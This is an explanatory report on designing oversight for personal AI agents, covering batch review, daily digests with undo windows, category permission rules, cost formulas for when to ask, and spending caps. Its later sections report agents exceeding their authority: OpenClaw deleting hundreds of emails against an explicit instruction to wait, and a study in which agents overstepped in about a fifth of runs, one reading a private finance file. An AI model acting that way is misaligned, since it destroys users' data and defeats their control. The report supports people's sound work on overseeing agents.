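Adding a large penalty for the lost contract wouldn't fix this. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the user loses it whether the next check comes one step later or ten. The penalty, like the time spent explaining a correction, is the same under every schedule, so it doesn't affect where checks go in the model. A checkpoint just before the deletion could catch an earlier mistake that would have led the agent to the wrong file. To catch a mistake in the deletion itself, the user has to see the exact action before it happens, which requires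 a queue or a single request.

The problem is biggest for the most accurate agents, because they are checked too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, the recommended schedule under Zhou and colleagues' model is one check at the end of the 16-step task. They acknowledge that the model leaves out lost money, social embarrassment and irreversible harm. For future work, they suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

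Another solution is to make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* goes further with YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user reviews and commits them. Until then, the agent sees the files as changed, but the originals stay the same. A checkpoint then works like a queue, because the user can still prevent everything on the list.

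Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed fewer answers from the user.

YoloFS can hold back changes to files, but not a message that has left the computer or a password that a stranger has read. Such protection is needed because 40% of the misuse reports in the same paper involved a permanent loss, counting only those where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered.

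### The case for batches and the hidden bad item

The best argument for batch review is that some mistakes are visible only when the user sees several actions together. A request to move Tuesday's meeting with Priya to Thursday afternoon looks reasonable, and so does a request an hour later to move Wednesday's call with her to the same afternoon. When both appear in a list of 12 calendar changes, the user sees that the assistant has booked her twice. Two orders for printer ink from different shops may also look fine alone, but they are obviously duplicates when listed together.

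Reviewing actions as a group also helps the user notice the assistant's habits. A user who sees eight personal letters filed under "receipts" can tell that the assistant has misunderstood what the folder is for, which would be hard to tell from one email. The user can then correct the misunderstanding once. Separate yes-or-no boxes don't encourage the user to do this.

The user also chooses when to review the actions. Someone who answers a request during a meeting only glances at it, but may have ten quiet minutes after lunch. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of participants disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work, but they had nothing else to do during the session.

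The main objection to batch review is that a long list can hide a bad item among good ones. If 39 lines are right, the user expects the fortieth to be right too, and one click approves them all, even if the fortieth is a mistaken deletion. A separate request would at least show that deletion alone on the screen. A later section covers the evidence on how often people reject plans and miss rare items, but the concern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

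Defenders of batches reply that the deletion should never have been in the list. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues that designers should decide explicitly how much oversight each kind of action gets, and that high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. Joshi describes a similar rule for individual requests, where the user can approve routine ones with a single tap but not those the software flags as dangerous. Designers can also limit the size of each batch and put unusual items at the top.

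This reply is convincing for actions that software can easily recognize, such as permanent deletions and payments. It is weaker when the danger depends on an action's content. A message that accepts the wrong job offer is technically the same kind of action as one that thanks a colleague for lunch. Software that sorts by type will put both in the same list, and the user will have to read every message to find the one that matters.

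No published experiment appears to directly compare batched with one-by-one approval of agent actions. Two recent studies come close. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action, screening by a model and standing rules, but has no batch condition. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, but the study varied the information in the requests, not how the software grouped them. Without a direct test, the claim that people review a batch more carefully is plausible but unproven.

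### Sixty actions in five interruptions

The assistant could combine these methods to handle its 60 actions. It files the 40 emails as they arrive, because the user can easily move them back, and shows them at two checkpoints of 20, sorted by folder. At 99% accuracy, each group of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. The 12 calendar changes wait in a queue until lunchtime, sorted by person, with a separate answer for each. The five messages wait in the same queue, shown in full, with no button to approve them all.

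The assistant asks for separate approval for each of the two purchases and for the permanent deletion. It also rechecks prices before buying and calendar slots before moving anything.

The user is now interrupted five times, by review sittings at lunchtime and in the late afternoon and by three separate requests. They still have to make 20 individual decisions and look through two lists of filed emails, so batching has removed far more interruptions than reading. It also causes delays, since a reply that a colleague needs at ten would wait in the queue until lunch. The assistant could ask about urgent messages straight away, but it would have to judge which ones are urgent, and each exception would add an interruption.

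## Daily digests: acting first and reporting at a set time

Under batch review, the assistant filed 40 emails before its user looked at them, because the user could easily move them back. A daily digest extends this approach to every action the user can reverse. The agent acts without asking and keeps a record. At a set time, it reports what it did, what it held back, and what it tried and failed to do. The user then reverses anything unwanted.

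### How a digest works

Before each action, the software checks whether the user could reverse it. If so, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, it asks the user or queues the action.

The software then logs enough detail to reverse the action. When it files an email, it records the message, the time, and the old and new folders. When it edits a document, it saves a copy of the earlier version.

At a set time, such as 6 p.m., the software turns the log into a report. One line might read "40 emails filed: 18 receipts, 12 newsletters, 10 from school", and the user can open each group and undo one item or all of them. The report should also list failures. If the agent couldn't move a dentist's appointment, a user who assumes it was moved will miss it.

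Undoing an action can cause new damage. If the user has edited a document since the agent changed it, restoring the old version erases the user's edits too. The software should check whether the item is still as the agent left it, and show both versions if it isn't. The software also has to undo actions in the right order. If the agent created a folder and moved eight invoices into it, the software has to move the invoices out before it removes the folder.

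People can easily confuse a digest with other scheduled messages from an agent. A briefing only provides information. Pulse, for example, gave ChatGPT subscribers a personalized update based on their interests and past conversations, according to aivancity's *Agent-Based AI*. A held action is one the agent will take at a stated time unless the user cancels it, such as sending an email at six.

| Message | What the agent has done when the user reads it | What happens if the user ignores it |
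|---|---|---|
| Digest | Acted | The actions stand, and the chance to undo them may run out |
| Briefing | Gathered information | Nothing |
| Held action | Prepared the action | The agent acts |
| Approval queue | Prepared the action | The agent doesn't act |

If an agent notifies the user of an action and waits before taking it, the user has a chance to prevent harm. A digest doesn't give the user that chance, because it reports actions the agent has already taken. But if the user never sees the notice, the agent goes ahead just as it would if the user had approved. A later section considers whether such silence is consent.

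### How long an action must stay reversible

Suppose the digest goes out at 18:00 every day and the user has usually read it and responded by 21:00. If the agent acts at 18:01, the user won't get a report until the next digest, almost 24 hours later, and may take up to three more hours to respond. The user must therefore still be able to reverse the action 27 hours after the agent took it.

In general, a digest gives the user a real chance to reverse every action only if:

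U > G + D

U is the undo window, the time during which someone can still cancel or reverse the action. G is the gap between digests, and D is the time the user takes to read a digest and respond.

If an agent files an email, the user can still undo it after reading the daily digest, because the email can be moved back at any time. The same is true of a file moved to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days. Free cancellation of a hotel booking for 24 hours is three hours too short, and a 30-second window for recalling a sent email is too short for any digest.

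Some actions that fail the test will still be reversible when the user reads about them. If the agent's actions are spread evenly over the day and the undo window U is between D and G + D, the share that the user can still reverse is (U − D) / G. For bookings with a 24-hour window, that share is 21/24, so the user can no longer reverse one in eight. For a 12-hour window, it is 9/24, so the user can no longer reverse more than 60% of them.

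D also varies much more than G. If someone ignores Friday's 6 p.m. digest until 9 a.m. on Monday, D is 63 hours, and the oldest action in the digest could be 87 hours old.

A designer can deal with short windows by timing the report to suit each action. If the agent books the hotel at 19:00 on Monday and the user needs three hours to respond, the notice has to go out by 16:00 on Tuesday, so the ordinary 18:00 digest is too late. The agent could send an early notice for that booking alone, but a user with many such bookings would soon be interrupted often again. Showing the deadline beside each item would also help the user deal with the hotel before the newsletters.

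### One fault, hundreds of emails

Agents often repeat a mistake. Suppose a company's shared mailbox receives messages around the clock, and a faulty filter makes the agent misfile 10 an hour. If the fault starts just after a digest, the agent misfiles 240 emails before the next digest if digests are daily, or 1,680 if they are weekly. If the user takes three hours to respond to the digest, the agent misfiles another 30.

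These are the worst cases. On average, a fault that starts at a random moment will misfile 120 emails before a daily digest and 840 before a weekly one. Each misfiling can be reversed, so the filter passes the undo test, but the work of repairing its mistakes keeps growing.

The design of the digest affects how much work it takes to correct misfiled emails. If it lists 240 emails separately, the user may have to find and move each one. If it groups them by the filter responsible, the user can move them back together and switch the filter off. The filter must be switched off, or the agent will misfile 10 more emails in the next hour.

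A limit on unreviewed actions would reduce the damage further. If the agent had to stop after 50 unreviewed email moves, this fault would trigger the limit in five hours. A working filter in a busy mailbox would trigger it too, so the limit would also stop the agent on ordinary days when nothing is wrong.

### When nobody reads the digest

A user who reads seven daily digests every Sunday effectively has a weekly digest, even if the agent reports on time every day, because the time between readings is what matters.

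If the user hasn't read a digest, the agent can carry its items over to the next one and put those with the nearest deadlines at the top. It can also send a reminder through another channel, such as a text message. Before the oldest unread item can no longer be undone, the agent can stop taking some kinds of action or go back to asking about them.

An agent should not pause everything by default when a user misses a digest, because someone on holiday may have set it up to keep filing email while they were away. Filing can be undone, so the agent can reasonably continue it up to a limit. It should stop booking hotels, because the next free-cancellation period may also expire before the user sees the booking. Users could choose other limits before a trip.

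Few products seem to stop when users leave reports unread. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks may be an exception. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* reports that they may pause automatically if the user leaves them unattended. But the stated purpose concerns notifications, and the article doesn't connect the pause to undoing an agent's work.

More frequent reports might not make people ignore a larger share of them. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* describes a trial in which 77 people used a stress-management app that sent notifications daily, occasionally or at times chosen using sensor data. The daily group viewed more notifications in total than the occasional group, and the share viewed didn't differ meaningfully. This was a small exploratory trial of reminders to use an app, so it is only a loose analogy for reports that a user needs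 to check for errors.

The software can record that a user opened the digest and scrolled to the end, but people can do both without reading it.

### The case for acting first

*Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), by the design agency AI Guild Blue, argues most directly for digests. It treats human attention as a limited supply that runs down with use, and argues against using it on filing and labelling that the user could undo with a click.

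AI Guild Blue therefore divides actions by stakes and reversibility:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act, log and offer undo | Let a written rule decide |
| High stakes | Act, then report in a digest | Ask a person beforehand |

The agency says that "a digest reviewed at 09:00 with coffee is real review", but that interrupting someone with the same items three times in an afternoon is not. It offers no measurements of how many errors people catch either way. It also keeps low-stakes actions in a log and out of the digest, so nobody would see the 240 misfiled emails unless they opened the log. A line in the digest giving the number of emails in each folder would make such a fault easier to spot.

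Acting first can save the user a lot of time. Suppose approving an email takes 15 seconds, reading its line in a digest takes two, and correcting a mistake takes 30. If the agent asks first, the user spends 10 minutes approving 40 emails. If it acts first and 1% of its decisions are wrong, the user spends 80 seconds reading the digest and an average of 12 seconds correcting mistakes, or about a minute and a half in all.

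With these numbers, the digest saves 13 seconds per email before counting corrections. Acting first is therefore quicker as long as the error rate multiplied by the average time needed to fix an error is less than 13 seconds. At a 1% error rate, that allows almost 22 minutes to fix each error. At 10%, it allows about two minutes. The calculation assumes that users catch every mistake under both arrangements, so it favours whichever one they read less carefully.

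Seeing the result can also make a decision easier. A user who is asked "Create a folder called Household and move 18 messages?" has to imagine the outcome. If the agent acts first, the user can open the folder and see whether the arrangement is useful. The agent can also finish while its user is in a meeting or asleep.

### What experiments on notifications and email found

Experiments have tested one part of this case, that people do better when messages arrive at set times. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) studied 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal use, an app controlled each person's notifications for two weeks in one of four ways: they arrived as usual, every hour, three times a day (9:00, 15:00 and 21:00), or never. Participants could still open any app to look for messages, and they answered a survey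 every evening.

People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported less inattention (by 0.65 standard deviations), less stress (0.56) and more productivity (0.58) than people who received them as usual. These are medium-sized effects. The batched group also unlocked their phones about a third less often.

They did worry more about missing important notifications, by 0.68 standard deviations. People who received no notifications were more anxious and had no clear improvement in attention. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit, so an hourly digest might offer little relief from constant requests.

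The findings have some weaknesses. Fitz and colleagues excluded 108 people who didn't complete enough surveys, although people dropped out at similar rates with and without the treatments. They also compared the groups on more than two dozen measures without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes some chance findings likely. Most of the results are self-reported. In *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the study, the researchers say they didn't collect objective measures of learning, such as memory.

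*Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015) describes an experiment in which 124 adults tried two ways of handling email, each for a week. In one week, they were asked to check it three times a day, with alerts off and the mailbox closed in between. In the other, they were asked to keep it open and check as often as they could. The order of the two weeks was random.

People checked their email 4.7 times a day in the limited week and 12.5 times in the other. On a scale from 0 to 4, their stress averaged 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the other, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations by the study's measure. They also felt less distracted by email in the limited week, but their mood and productivity ratings barely changed.

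About two-thirds of the participants were students, and the study had advertised for people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email. Even these volunteers checked their email more often, on average, than the three times allowed. Kushlev says in UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress* that people find it hard to resist the temptation to check. Someone waiting for an evening digest might similarly keep opening the agent's log.

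*For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) reports similar results from a Dutch financial company that introduced set times for email. Employees in the programme had fewer email interruptions than a comparison group and were less emotionally exhausted immediately afterwards. The paper describes earlier evidence on email batching as mixed.

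These experiments measured stress, attention and interruptions. None asked people to oversee an agent, which could mean finding a misfiled invoice among 39 correct emails and undoing the mistake before a deadline. The results support sending routine reports two or three times a day for the user's comfort, but they don't show that calmer users catch more mistakes. The greater worry about missing something suggests that people would want to hear about urgent problems immediately.

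### How current agents report their work

The leading personal agents already act between conversations, but their makers mostly describe records that users can open and approvals for important actions.

Voorhees reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that, in the first days after their launch, OpenAI's Dots had a Recent Activity view that showed the day's work. Each user could have only one dot, so its conversation soon became long, and the search function didn't cover it. He had to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day. This is inconvenient in general, but it is a more serious problem when a user needs to find an action and reverse it before a deadline.

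OpenAI's dots do ask before acting in some cases. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. AI Guild Blue reports that OpenAI also advised users at launch to review consequential work. That advice leaves users to decide which work is consequential and when to review it.

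Meta's agent, Muse, also keeps working after its user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a "complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". Because the trail includes plans, a user who happens to look can stop an action before it happens. Muse returns to the user when something changes or it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something. A separate agent, the Sentinel, checks anything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user when necessary.

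An audit trail could supply the contents of a digest, but a user has to remember to open the trail. Meta doesn't describe a fixed time for reporting or a button to reverse each action.

OpenAI has replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, and aivancity says users can set up their own daily summaries and briefings. OpenAI also offers scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer projects that lets users follow its progress and approve important actions. A user could presumably schedule an evening summary of what an agent had done. However, the model would be describing its own work, and a later section covers how accurate such accounts are. The summary would also need working undo controls to be a full digest.

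WhatsApp Business describes a related product for businesses, a Meta agent that answers a company's customers and also briefs the owner. The owner may learn a lot from the briefing, but can't use it to take back a wrong answer that a customer has already relied on.

### Harm that undo does not reach

Someone who learns from a digest at six that the agent sent a confidential file at ten can only try to limit the damage.

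Supporters of digests accept this, so they restrict the pattern to reversible actions. In their view, the agent should have asked before sending the file. That answer works if the software can tell which actions are reversible, but technical reversibility is not the only consideration.

An email might arrive at nine asking the user to call a hospital by noon. If the agent files it under "newsletters", the user can move it back at any time but must still call by noon, so the practical undo window is three hours. An agent that applies the condition U > G + D only to the filing would get the wrong answer, because the deadline is in the message. The agent has to recognize that the email is urgent, and it has already failed to do that if it mistook the email for a newsletter.

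Access to private information is another awkward case, because once the agent has read a folder, the user can't undo it. A digest can report the access and let the user block it in future.

The greatest difficulty arises when an agent's actions affect other people. OpenAI suggests that a dot could spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. If it rearranged them without asking and notified everyone, the organizer could quickly restore the old timetable, but a volunteer who had already arranged childcare for the new shift would have to change plans again and might trust the next notice less.

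Messages can also be hard to undo fully. Meta says Muse can negotiate for its user, for instance to get a higher price for a car. If an agent offers to accept $9,000, the seller may be able to withdraw the offer, but the buyer will still know that the seller would consider that price. An apology or correction can help, but it is another action with its own effects.

Designers can make some actions easier to reverse. For example, Muse can pay through Link, a service that covers eligible purchases with no-fee returns and a return guarantee. This gives the user longer to change their mind about a pair of shoes, though they still have to send the shoes back. Even with this protection, Muse asks the user before buying.

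For the assistant with 60 actions a day, the 40 filed emails can be reported in a digest, provided the assistant flags anything that looks urgent. Suppose seven of the 12 calendar changes affect only the user's own reminders and working time, so they can go in the digest too. The other five involve other people, so the assistant should ask before making them, as it should before sending the five messages, making the two purchases or permanently deleting the file. The digest covers 47 actions, and the user decides on the other 13 beforehand. If the assistant moved the file to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of permanently deleting it, the digest could cover 48.

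## Permission by category: rules set by what is at stake

A daily digest suits only actions the user can reverse, so the software needs a way to sort actions before the agent takes them. With permission by category, the user sets a standing rule for each kind of consequence. An "allow" rule lets the agent go ahead, an "ask" rule stops it until the user answers, and a "never" rule blocks the action.

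For the assistant with 60 actions a day, a user might allow filing and changes to their own calendar, forbid permanent deletion, and choose "ask" for purchases, messages and appointments that involve other people. The assistant would then take 47 actions freely, ask about 12 and not delete the file, and the same rules would apply the next day.

### Why tool names make poor categories

An agent acts through tools with technical names such as "update_record" or "manage_event", and the simplest system would attach a rule to each name. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a service send the agent a list of the tools it offers. New tools can appear during a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that no central authority checks whether the tools' names and descriptions fully cover what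 the tools do.

Tool names also group actions poorly. A tool called "manage_event" might create a private reminder or cancel a meeting with eight people. An agent could spend money through a shop's checkout, a travel site's booking tool or an upgrade button in a note-taking app, so blocking only the tool called "checkout" would leave the other two open.

Ting Yan's paper instead bases its permission categories on four consequences that people without a software background can recognize: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A single rule about spending then covers all three tools and any the agent discovers later.

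Like sorting a batch by type, such categories can group trivial messages with important ones. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, such as asking about every message except those to the user's sister. But someone has to maintain each exception. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse sorting blocks safe actions, while very fine sorting makes the classifier itself hard to maintain.

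### Sorting actions by their stakes

Four questions help to place an action:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | How large is the harm? | Does it affect others? | Does it use private data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a recipe to another folder | Yes | Small | No | No |
| Cancel a dinner for eight | Only by inviting everyone again | Small | Yes | No |
| Buy a $400 flight | Perhaps, for a fee | Medium | No | Some |
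| Read bank statements | No | Depends where the data goes | No | Yes |
| Permanently delete the only copy of a contract | No | Large | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The most serious answer should usually decide the rule. Turning the answers into points and adding them up would be a mistake. Reading bank statements costs nothing and changes nothing, so it could get a low total even though it exposes the user's finances. Yan records the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action for this reason.

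One action can also fall into several categories. If an agent orders a birthday present, it spends money and sends a friend's address to a shop. Suppose the user has chosen "allow" for sending addresses to shops and "ask" for spending. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a scheme in which the software checks the "never" rules, then the "allow" rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. The rule about addresses could therefore let the purchase through.

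Yan's software applies the most restrictive matching rule, so it would ask the user for permission. That is safer for people who write their rules one category at a time, without thinking about how the rules overlap. The software also asks when no rule matches or when it can't classify a tool confidently.

### When a request is worth the interruption

An agent has more reason to ask permission when the stakes are high, but every request takes some of the user's attention. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how to weigh the two using expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

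His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was in between, LookOut asked the user. The two thresholds changed with the circumstances. For instance, an unwanted calendar was more annoying when the user was concentrating on other work, so LookOut needed a higher probability before it acted.

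The same approach gives a simple rule for permission requests, although Horvitz did not write it in this form. It needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action.
- q is the chance that the user, if asked, catches an unwanted action and refuses it.
- L is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of interrupting the user.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still suffers the loss whenever they miss an unwanted action, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

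c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c.

Suppose an interruption costs the user $0.30, counting a few seconds of reading and the effort of returning to other work. If the agent files an email, there might be a 5% chance that the user doesn't want it there, a 50% chance that they would notice, and a loss of $1 in time spent searching for it. Asking first would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 = $0.025, far less than the $0.30 interruption.

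For a $400 purchase with a 2% chance of being unwanted, the result is 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 = $4, so the agent should ask. But if the shop accepts returns and a mistake costs only $20 in postage and trouble, the result falls to $0.20 and asking is no longer worthwhile. A rule that covers all spending would treat both purchases the same way.

The choice between "ask" and "never" also depends on B, the benefit to the user when the agent takes a wanted action. If the agent never takes the action, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. The table compares all three rules, using invented values for the benefit and for the loss from a deletion.

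| Action | p | q | L | B | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an email | 0.05 | 0.5 | $1 | $0.20 | **$0.05** | $0.33 | $0.19 |
| Make a $400 purchase | 0.02 | 0.5 | $400 | $10 | $8.00 | **$4.30** | $9.80 |
| Permanently delete an old file | 0.02 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $2 | $40.00 | $20.30 | **$1.96** |

Deleting the file gets a "never" rule because the user can do it themselves, so the agent would save them very little. Asking first would still leave a 1% chance of losing something valuable.

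The calculation leaves out cases where the user refuses an action they wanted. If users refused 5% of the purchases they wanted, it would cost about $0.49 per request, which is not enough to change the answer for the $400 purchase but could matter for cheaper ones.

Nobody can measure p and q precisely for their own inbox. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly instead of assigning a value to every outcome. The formula is still useful for checking how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. Asking about the $400 purchase would still be worthwhile if an interruption cost 13 times as much. The loss is harder to standardize, because people disagree about which actions are risky.

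### What changes when users stop reading

Asking becomes less valuable as q falls. If the user catches only 10% of unwanted purchases, asking about the $400 purchase prevents an expected loss of $0.80. At 3% it prevents $0.24, less than the cost of the interruption. Asking breaks even when the user catches 3.75% of unwanted purchases, or about one in 27.

If the user barely reads the request, dropping it lowers the expected loss only from $8.06 to $8, so the purchase still isn't safe. The designer needs to improve the request so that people notice mistakes, or reduce the loss, for example by limiting the agent to shops with free returns.

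Some requests may also reduce the attention a user gives to others. Suppose 40 requests about filing tire the user so much that q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for the day's two purchases, each worth $400. That adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.02 × $400 = $3.20 per purchase, or $6.40 in all. This adds $0.16 to the cost of each filing request, so the true value of c is $0.46. A designer who counts only the time spent clicking will ask too often. The size of this effect depends on how much attention declines, which the next section examines.

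### Testing whether software can sort the tools

A rule about deletion is useful only if the software recognizes the tools that delete things. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to sort the tools into categories. The model reads each tool's name, its description and the form of input it accepts. The program saves the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent tries to use a tool.

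To test it, three people independently labelled 120 tools from a collection of 538. They recorded what each tool could do, whether it handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anyone or anything beyond the user's environment. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69% of those 100 tools. It matched the main label for 90%, ignoring missing or extra secondary labels. But secondary labels can matter a great deal. If a tool mostly edits documents but can also delete them, and the model labels it only "modify", a rule against deletion won't stop the tool from deleting documents.

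Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category, and it wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11% and raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had been confident about the wrong label.

Simpler methods did worse. Matching keywords such as "delete" or "send" produced the exact set of labels for 43.3% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. Sorting tools into broad "read", "write" and "admin" permissions, as many online services do, produced it for 16.7%.

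The test was deliberately difficult, with many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary tools might produce fewer errors. But Yan did not test tools whose makers had written misleading descriptions. When the model classified the same tools repeatedly, five of ten ambiguous tools received different action labels from one attempt to the next, while ten clear ones always got the same labels.

Because the program saves its labels, a single mistake can affect every later use of a tool, but a person only has to correct it once. For an assistant with a few dozen tools, checking the labels by hand would probably be worth the effort, at least for tools that can spend, send or delete.

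Even a perfect label describes only what a tool can do. Yan's software does not examine the details of how the agent is about to use the tool, so it can't distinguish a $5 purchase from a $5,000 one. Rules about amounts or recipients need software that reads the details of each action before allowing it.

### Why small actions need a running total

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.5, the formula justifies asking only about losses above $30. An agent could therefore make 40 purchases of $25 in one day, spending $1,000 without asking.

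If the agent's mistakes were independent, it would spend 2% of the money, or $20, on unwanted purchases on average. But one fault can cause the whole series of purchases. Suppose the agent orders coffee, the confirmation page fails to load, and the agent repeats the order 39 times. The user wanted one order, and the other 39 cost $975. The software has to treat the series as one decision, which requires a running total.

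European payment law deals with a similar problem. When someone pays online, their bank or other payment provider normally has to check their identity using at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this check for small payments, but it also limits how many can go through in a row:

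| Payment | Limit for one payment | Limit on previous payments since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Online or otherwise remote | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| Contactless, in person | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |

The limits on a series count only previous payments, so on a literal reading a payer who has reached the limit can make one more. For online payments, that allows up to €130 under the limit on total value and €180 (six payments of €30) under the limit on the number of payments.

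A limit on the total amount and a limit on the number of payments stop different faults. If an agent repeatedly makes a €1 payment, the limit on the number stops it after six, while the limit on the total would allow 101. The regulation requires only one of these limits, but an agent's software could apply both.

The regulation also has something like standing rules. A payer can create a list of trusted payees, or set up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The provider must check the payer's identity when the payer creates or changes either arrangement, but can skip the check for later payments within it. An agent's permissions could work the same way, with a careful check whenever someone loosens a rule and few interruptions while the agent stays within it. The agent should not be able to change the rules.

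These exemptions are only an analogy, because identity checks are meant to stop thieves. An agent with the user's permission to pay can still buy something the user doesn't want.

The amounts may soon change as well. The Council of the EU unanimously adopted new payment laws on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after its official publication. In *PSD3 and PSR*, the law firm A&L Goodbody expects new technical standards to replace the present ones and adjust the exemptions.

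Payment protocols designed for agents can include similar limits in a spending mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. A mandate might cover printer supplies, up to $40 an order and $100 a month, until the end of March. The monthly limit matters because an agent could split a $120 order into three orders of $40, each within the per-order limit. As with the shared budget in Peng's example, the monthly total has to include orders still waiting for approval and orders from other agents.

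### Keeping the rule outside the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

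Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She called it a "rookie mistake". The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger.

Yue thinks the large inbox triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait. Compaction shortens a long conversation, and it can also make Claude Code lose a limit. She wasn't certain that compaction was the whole cause, since she had also tried to remove instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed some.

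Yue's instruction was effectively an "ask" rule for deletion, but it existed only as text for the model to follow. A rule enforced by other software would have survived the compaction, and that software would have held any delete command until she answered. She could also have given the agent access to read and label mail but not delete it.

Afterwards, OpenClaw told Yue it had saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. That rule had the same weakness, because the model still had to read and follow it.

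Separate software can fail too, as Yan's test shows. An agent may also find another route to the same result, so blocking the delete button in an email program may not be enough if the agent can run commands on the computer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* therefore recommends layered limits, including restricted access to files and networks, caps on how often the agent can use a service, and budgets. A cap of 20 deletions an hour wouldn't have prevented Yue's first loss, but it would have given her time to reach the computer.

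### How often agents exceed their authority

Yue's case was not isolated. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's permission. They then varied the setting, the pressure on the agent and the possible harm to create 286 tasks.

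They ran every task with four models, each at a low and a high level of reasoning, in three programs for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. They left the unauthorized actions possible to measure the models' own restraint. Each task could also be finished without those actions, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. In one task, an agent that was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file. The rate was almost the same at the low reasoning level (19.3%) as at the high level (19.1%).

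Higher stakes didn't reliably make the agents more careful either. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action caused direct harm to safety or privacy. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a good reason to enforce rules about stakes in separate software, since the models can't be relied on to apply them.

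Such rules would still miss some overreach. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the cases in which agents exceeded their authority. A user who allows all low-stakes actions would probably never be asked about many of these cases.

The 19.2% figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, because the tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Within those tasks it may be too low, since the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed beforehand. Even if p were that high for filing an email, the formula would give 0.192 × 0.5 × $1, or about $0.10, and asking still wouldn't be worthwhile. For purchases, however, the threshold for asking would fall from $30 to about $3.

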